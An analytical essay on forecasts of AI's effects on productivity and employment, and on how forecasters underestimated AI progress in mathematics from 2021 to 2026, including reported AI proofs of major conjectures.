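The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known modest forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It concerns total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour or capital doesn't explain. Acemoglu used a standard result called Hulten's theorem, which says that for small changes

TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

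The calculation has four inputs:

- AI could help with 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic value. This came from a 2023 study by OpenAI and university researchers of what language models could do.
- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years. This came from a study of computer vision, since nobody had a comparable figure for language models. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks.
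- AI would save 27% of labour costs on those tasks, the average from two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support.
- Labour makes up 53.5% of costs, so the total saving per task is 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this was too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and judge. He lowered the estimate to 0.53% to allow for harder tasks.

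Later evidence affects Acemoglu's inputs unequally. The first looks too low because it describes what models could do in 2023. The share of freelance projects that models complete has since risen from 2.5% to 41%. The second input, 23%, also looks low. By late 2024, workers were already using generative AI in 1% to 5% of their hours, a range that includes the 4.6% Acemoglu estimated for 2034.

The evidence on time savings is mixed. OpenAI estimated that experts doing office tasks would save about 11% of their time by trying GPT-5 first and redoing the tasks it failed, which is less than Acemoglu assumed. With the success rates of spring 2026, the same formula gives a saving of 44%. The table below shows how the total changes with the time saved.

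| Share of tasks affected | Saving on labour costs | TFP gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 19.9% (every task exposed in 2023) | 27% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 19.9% | 50% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 50% | 10.7% | 1.0% |

Workers' own reports suggest that Acemoglu's forecast is too low. In late 2024, they said AI was saving them 1.4% of all working hours. Multiplied by labour's share of costs, that is a productivity gain of 0.75%, more than Acemoglu expected in a decade. But METR's experiment with programmers showed that people misjudge how much time AI saves them, and a worker who finishes early may not produce anything more.

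The formula itself is harder to update because Hulten's theorem covers small savings on existing tasks and leaves out new products and scientific discoveries. Acemoglu acknowledged this and judged that AI would not transform science within ten years. AI has since proved major mathematical theorems, which weakens that judgment, although a new proof may take decades to affect economic output.

### Larger forecasts

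In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into Acemoglu's formula. Their results ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68, which is ten times Acemoglu's figure. Economists who accept the same theory can disagree by a factor of ten or more because they rely on different studies of tasks.

Goldman Sachs gave a higher forecast in 2023, saying generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for a decade once most firms had adopted it. Briggs co-wrote that forecast and also defends the near-zero figure for 2025. The two are compatible because the forecast is about the effect of using AI, while the 2025 figure is about the effect of buying the equipment.

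Business leaders expect something in between. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had not affected their productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. The productivity gain is about 0.5% a year, seven times Acemoglu's rate. Executives know their own plans, but since most have seen no effect so far, they have little experience of what AI does to a firm.

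The largest forecasts come from models in which AI does research. Economists often describe the growth of technology, *A*, as

growth rate of *A* = *δR* / *Aᵝ*,

where *R* is research effort, *δ* a constant and *β* the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. When *β* is positive, constant effort produces slower and slower progress. For technology to grow steadily, research effort must grow *β* times as fast. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated *β* at about 3 for the US economy. If research effort grows 4% a year, technology therefore grows about 1.3% a year.

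If AI could do everything a researcher does and the number of AI researchers doubled every year, a continuous growth rate of 69%, the same formula would give technology growth of about 23% a year. Faster growth would also pay for more computers, and so for more AI researchers. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined whether such feedback could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They found it plausible but thought that nobody should be confident either way. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, compared with 32 years at 2.2%.

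The main objection is that some tasks may stay slow. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. If every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions and AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous, output can grow at most tenfold, and the limit disappears only if AI makes all of the work instantaneous. Drug trials and factory construction could plausibly be part of the last 10%.

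The forecasts differ mainly because Acemoglu's formula suits an AI that makes some tasks cheaper, while the research models suit an AI that replaces researchers altogether. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast is evidence that the feedback has begun in one industry, but we can infer little from it about industries where progress requires physical experiments.

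### The Solow paradox and the productivity J-curve

Economists had a similar argument about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US productivity growth had been slow since the early 1970s, at about 1.5% a year, even though firms were buying more and more computers. Growth was roughly twice as fast from 1995 to 2004, then slowed again.

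In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) offered an explanation for why productivity figures can understate the early effect of a major new technology. A firm that adopts one must also retrain staff, redesign its processes and reorganise its data. The results are valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count them as output.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and it moves ten of them to reorganising the firm around AI. Measured output falls to 90 units, and productivity appears to drop by 10%, although the ten are producing a useful asset. Once the reorganisation is finished, all 100 return to their old jobs and produce 115 units. Measured productivity rises 28% from its low point, but the real improvement over the original 100 units is 15%. Measured productivity therefore dips below its true level and then grows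 faster than true productivity, forming a J-shaped curve.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the idea to computer hardware and software. Adding the uncounted assets made US TFP 15.9% higher by the end of 2017 than in the official figures. A correction this large shows that the mismeasurement can be serious, but AI may not follow the same path.

Sceptics reply that a lag can excuse any absence of results, because people can credit AI if productivity rises and say the benefits are still coming if it doesn't. The history of computers could justify a long wait, since productivity growth accelerated in 1995, 14 years after the IBM PC was released. The same delay after ChatGPT would last until 2036.

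The objection is fair to anyone who cites the J-curve without a date or a measurement, but the theory can be tested because it requires firms to be doing a lot of uncounted work now. Surveys could ask how many hours employees spend redesigning their work around AI. If they spend very few, there is no hidden investment to pay off later. The finding that most firms use AI only lightly suggests, for now, that those hours are few, and that the simplest reason for the small effect is that most people still don't use AI much.

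There is some weak evidence that AI is already raising productivity. Soto and colleagues grouped industries by exposure to AI and found that productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services. But the gap between the groups has been fairly stable over time, so it may reflect lasting differences between industries such as software and hotels. The exposed industries could have been growing faster long before language models existed.

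### Young workers and total employment

Employment figures also depend on which workers they count. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) did not find widespread job losses, but it found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

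Both results can be true because the affected group is small. If young people in exposed jobs make up 3% of a workforce, a 19% shortfall among them lowers total employment by less than 0.6%. Ordinary employment growth can offset that loss within a year or so, especially if firms hire fewer beginners without dismissing anyone.

The cause of the decline is less certain. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak market for beginners explains part of the decline. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* adds that if AI isn't yet raising productivity much, it can't be replacing many workers. That is a good argument about the whole economy, but it is weaker for a group as small as junior programmers, since AI could do much of their former work without visibly changing national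 productivity.

### What to expect by 2029

The forecasts imply different figures for autumn 2029, three years after the latest data. The table assumes each effect starts now, although Goldman Sachs expected the full effect only after widespread adoption.

| Forecast | Extra productivity growth a year | Extra productivity by autumn 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | 0.2% |
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | about 0.5 points | 1.4% |
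| Aghion and Bunel's median | 0.68 points | 2.1% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 points | 4.6% |

National data will not be able to distinguish the effect in the first row from zero, because the underlying trend is uncertain. It could be the 1.5% a year of the 2010s or the 2.3% since 2019, a gap larger than any of the first three effects. The Goldman Sachs forecast is easier to check. Added to the long-run average of 2.2%, it implies growth of about 3.7% a year, faster than during the computer boom. If output per hour grows by 3.5% or more a year until late 2029, Acemoglu's estimate will be very hard to defend. If it grows by 2% or less, those who expect large gains will need evidence of uncounted investment to explain the delay.

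Comparisons between industries could give an answer sooner. Soto and colleagues name three signs of a broader change: a widening productivity gap between more and less exposed industries, a link between AI investment and productivity gains, and a lasting change in employment among exposed groups. Supporters of the J-curve should expect the productivity gap to widen before national productivity rises, while sceptics should expect the gap to stay roughly the same.

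The boldest prediction, that AI will automate research, will also be tested first. Several *AI 2027* forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. If it does, and the US economy is still growing at 2% to 3% a year in 2030, that would be strong evidence for the economists who expect slow physical and organisational tasks to limit growth. If no such researcher has arrived by then, the same growth rate will show only that the forecast date was wrong.

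## Forecasts and changing standards in mathematics, 2021 to 2026

Economic forecasts about AI will take years to check, but many forecasts about AI in mathematics can already be checked. Contest scores and checked proofs have dates, and several groups recorded their predictions beforehand, which is unusual. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* remarks that nearly every AI paper calls progress fast, but few people say how fast or whether anyone predicted it.

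### What forecasters expected

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of contest problems that Steinhardt's group had released. The best model then solved about 7% of them. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. The 2025 forecast surprised Steinhardt, whose own range might not have reached 50%. In June 2022 a Google model scored 50.3%, about three years earlier than forecast.

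*AI forecasting two years in* places that result in the far right tail of the forecasts and says the experts Steinhardt talked to had also underestimated progress. A forecaster commenting on *AI forecasting one year in* noted that Hypermind's interface sometimes limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain some of the overconfidence. But the forecaster thought 50.3% would very probably have been above their 95th percentile even without that limit.

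The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, including experts in the subject and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening that early, and experts had given 8.6%.

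When Epoch AI released its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected its problems to resist AI for at least several years. A month later, OpenAI's o3 solved a quarter of them. Epoch later added a harder set, Tier 4. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining Tier 4 problem that no AI model had solved (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*).

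| Forecast made | Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Best MATH score by June 2022 | About 13% | 50.3% |
| June to October 2022 | The MATH score models went on to reach | Probability of 9.3% (superforecasters) or 21.4% (experts) | Reached |
| June to October 2022 | IMO gold by July 2025 | Probability of 2.3% (superforecasters) or 8.6% (experts) | Reached |
| November 2024 | FrontierMath resists AI | At least several years | Hardest tier solved in 22 months |

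All four forecasts were too cautious, but a single low probability is hard to fault, because someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of a hundred events should expect two or three of them to happen. The forecasts were also too cautious on the tournament's other two questions about AI benchmarks, which did not concern mathematics. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are better read as one large surprise than as four separate ones. Had they been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' odds and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

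The same forecasters overestimated progress in other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a formula that extended the current trend.

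### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

None of the AI systems that reached gold level in 2025 solved the contest's hardest problem. A year later, several systems earned perfect scores, but by then the more important results were on problems that no person had solved.

OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as exactly solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the proof, and the many other results released with it, to an internal model.

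The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number *x* had an independent 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, one would expect about 78,628 primes below a million. There are 78,498, a difference of about 130. If the hypothesis is true, this difference never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count, which is 1,000 in this case. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved a generalised version of the hypothesis. The proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reported the next day that the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library had full confidence in the proof.

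Progress toward this result can also be measured in more than one way. The hypothesis can also be stated as a claim that certain points, the zeros of a function, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had known only that each point lies less than 1/2 from the line, and an earlier AI proof had lowered that limit to 3/8, a quarter of the way to zero. But Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who chronicled these months on his blog, judged in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the earlier proof already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have.

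Two weeks later OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any smooth space with the same overall shape as the four-dimensional sphere is also the same as that sphere for the purposes of calculus. The disproof appeared in six papers dated 4 December. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, while the papers contain arguments for infinitely many. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Kim Morrison was delighted because one of OpenAI's two routes uses tools that Morrison had helped to invent. That route had no Lean proof yet, and Morrison invited readers to use their own AI models to produce one.

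### Remembering what one expected

After such a run, it is easy to feel that anyone could have predicted it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this tendency, called hindsight bias, in 1975. Participants read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judged how probable four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those who were told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Fischhoff told other groups that one of the other three outcomes had happened, and each group tended to rate the outcome it was given as more probable. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, and the bias persisted.

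In a related study that year, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to forecast the results of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later recalled their forecasts, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened. People probably misremember their 2021 expectations of AI in the same way. A forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 looks cautious now, but a specialist thought it was bold when it appeared.

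The evening before the Riemann announcement, someone at dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years off. The next day, a reader of the blog commented that it had been "*very* predictable". Such a comment is normally worthless after the event, but this reader could point to earlier messages and a one-penny bet.

Hindsight bias makes a result seem less surprising, and the "AI effect" makes it seem less intelligent. Before 1997 many people treated chess as a test of intelligence, but once a computer had beaten the world champion they called its method mere calculation. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes standards shifting in the same way in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely do school contests, and in 2025 they won gold. Early in 2026 they were solving open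 problems, but perhaps only those that nobody had tried. Then a model took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) calls this a shell game, in which each achievement stops counting as soon as it arrives and the next one becomes the real test. He asks whether he would have called the news of September 2026 the start of a technological singularity if it had reached him twenty years earlier, and answers yes. The idea is sound, since it fixes the standard before the result. But Aaronson is relying on his memory of what sceptics would have said in 2006, and Fischhoff's experiments give reason to distrust such memories, so forecasts written at the time are better evidence.

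Aaronson's own standard has moved too. In September 2025, Willison (2025) quoted him as saying that AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper if it had to be correct and good, but could help an expert get unstuck. Aaronson presented this as remarkable news. Fourteen months later, Yupan Liu posted a proof, made with the help of AI, that QIP(2) = PSPACE, which means that a certain kind of quantum proof needs only two messages to be as powerful as one with many. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that this would have been among the year's top results in the field as recently as 2025. Yet only days after the proof appeared, he had to remind himself that "it had even happened", and he reported that nobody was surprised by the use of AI.

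The theorem is no easier than it would have been in 2025, but it came out in the same week as a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and a proof of the exact exponent for multiplying matrices. An observer who judges each month by how surprising the news feels will therefore report a slowdown whenever results keep arriving at a high but constant rate.

### When changing the test is fair

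People sometimes have good reason to change a standard after a result, because success can reveal that the test was narrower than they had thought. If a model wins at chess but can do little else, then chess does not require general intelligence, and it would be odd to keep using chess to measure it.

In mathematics, the revised standard is understanding. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Thurston died in 2012, so he can't be accused of inventing this standard to belittle language models. A critic who first demands new theories in the week after a famous conjecture is settled would find it harder to rebut that charge.

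Other mathematicians have taken up the same theme. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) criticises the "excessive emphasis on automated solving of open problems" and wants AI to support mathematical understanding and the people who pursue it. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen to it. Aaronson, who hosted the essay, describes its theme as a last stronghold, in which people impose their will about what is interesting. This view concerns who should choose the questions, not what AI can do, so no future result could refute it and it hardly counts as moving the goalposts.

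Controlled tests also support a more cautious reading of the headlines. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none.

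Yet First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on fresh research problems, found in October that the best system solved nine out of ten, and GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven. The same model scores 3% or 70% in research mathematics, depending on the problems. First Proof used questions that its contributors had already solved in at most 12 pages, while Thomas Bloom picked open questions for their interest and difficulty.

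The 3% also needs two qualifications. First, the budget was $300 a problem, while Aaronson puts the computing cost of OpenAI's Millennium Prize solution at $15 million or more, at least 50,000 times as much. Second, a set of problems still open in August 2026 excludes everything AI had solved by July, so the AI effect is built into the benchmark. It is a good measure of what remains to be done and of how models compare, but a poor measure of how much they have improved.

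### Failed predictions by enthusiasts

Enthusiasts who cite sceptics' failed forecasts as proof that AI always arrives early are also being selective, because optimistic forecasts have failed too. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true. The theorem took longer, unless one counts proofs in which a computer only checked cases that people had set up.

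Recent forecasts by company leaders have a mixed record. In April 2024 Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, or within two years. In autumn 2025 the best agent still failed nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce, but most firms surveyed in 2026 had seen no effect on their productivity. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. His forecast was close for Anthropic but too early for most other companies.

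Altman also wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights". This happened in mathematics, but his wording was so loose that a much smaller discovery would have satisfied it. Musk's prediction was bolder and therefore easier to prove wrong.

*AI 2027* is a fairer test because it contains dates and quantities, and two of its authors graded it themselves. They estimated that progress had run at about 65%, and later 75%, of the forecast pace. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and had AI surpass the best human programmers 23 months later, in March 2027. At 65% of the pace, that would take 35 months, until March 2028. At 75%, it would take about 31 months, until November 2027. Both dates are only extrapolations, since the scenario depends on progress speeding up as AI takes over research. On these estimates, a forecast that many readers dismissed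 as science fiction would be about 8 to 12 months late.

### How forecasters changed their minds

Ajeya Cotra admitted in March 2026 that the January forecasts about software were too conservative. Cotra had put the 20th percentile for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 at about 15 hours and the 80th at about 40. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is well within that range.

Mathematics surprised Cotra more. In January, Cotra named two tasks in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of completing one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of completing the other. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives the scores as of 13 August.

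| Area | Task given about 80% | August | Task given about 20% | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Match a ten-year-old at Pokémon | Done | Match a practised top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of festival standard | Not done, but possible by December |
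| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as a classic | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |

At these odds, Cotra should have expected five successes by December. By mid-August there were four, counting the doubtful cases as successes. This is close to good calibration, and by Cotra's own summary, milestones had arrived 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Whether the last task was a success depends on what counts as a paper. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that it could not explain its results well enough to write them up.

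Cotra also warns that the milestones are easier for AI than most work because they had to be easy to specify. Choosing predictions that can be graded therefore biases the record towards fast progress.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews researchers for a podcast, revised his forecasts more drastically. On an episode of Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

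Ege Erdil still expects a longer timeline but has also shortened it. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu were the guests on the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which compares AI with the industrial revolution, when changes in farming, transport, law and finance were needed as well as more horsepower. In a debate on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If the podcast title reflects Erdil's view at the time, the expected date has moved some 15 years earlier in less than two years. Erdil is the more cautious of the two, but this forecast is roughly the same as Patel's earlier one.

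A changed forecast may concern whether a statement is true or when someone will prove it, and Aaronson's views on these two questions about P ≠ NP shifted by very different amounts. He lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture. The proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%, he wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). A day later, he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

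### Whether success in mathematics carries over

AI solved well-defined mathematical problems by being extremely persistent and by connecting ideas from distant fields. Patel argues that this skill should be more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians, because mathematicians also want theories, while the companies mainly want a method that measurably works and can do without the theory. Patel's example is the transformer, whose ingredients were familiar before 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have put them together two years earlier.

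The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. This is a good reply for problems that somebody has already posed, but it helps less with deciding which expensive experiment to run. A computer can check a Lean proof with little compute, while testing a training method at full scale may tie up a data centre for weeks. METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic had doubled supports Patel on research with clear measures of success, where the analogy with mathematics is closest.

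Mathematics allows a useful comparison because the same models do tasks that differ in how easily people can check them. In First Proof's October test, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems, but reviewers found adequate citations in only four of its solutions. The best system got nine right, yet a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition. There is hardly any evidence for new concepts, and there may not be for a long time. A section of Patel's interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson is titled "The verification loop on conceptual breakthroughs can be a century long".

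Outside mathematics, the pattern is similar, with exceptions. Cotra found that AI was well ahead of schedule in mathematics but far from handling weddings, and the models METR tested did poorly on tasks that call for judgment. But scores on the Remote Labor Index, which people have to grade by hand, rose steeply in the year to November. AI is therefore also improving at work that a program cannot check, at least where a person can tell good from bad in a few minutes. Progress is harder to make and to measure when nobody knows for years whether a decision was right, because AI companies have little to train on and forecasters have little to score.

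In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton thinks it plausible that for several years AI will be vastly superhuman in formal subjects but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs. The mathematician Daniel Litt took a similar position in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. The evidence from 2026 fits both views, but it would also fit a shorter lag, with other work following mathematics within a year or two. First Proof will run its next test in the first half of January 2027. If its reviewers again grade exposition and citation as well as correctness, rapid improvement in exposition and citation would support the shorter lag.
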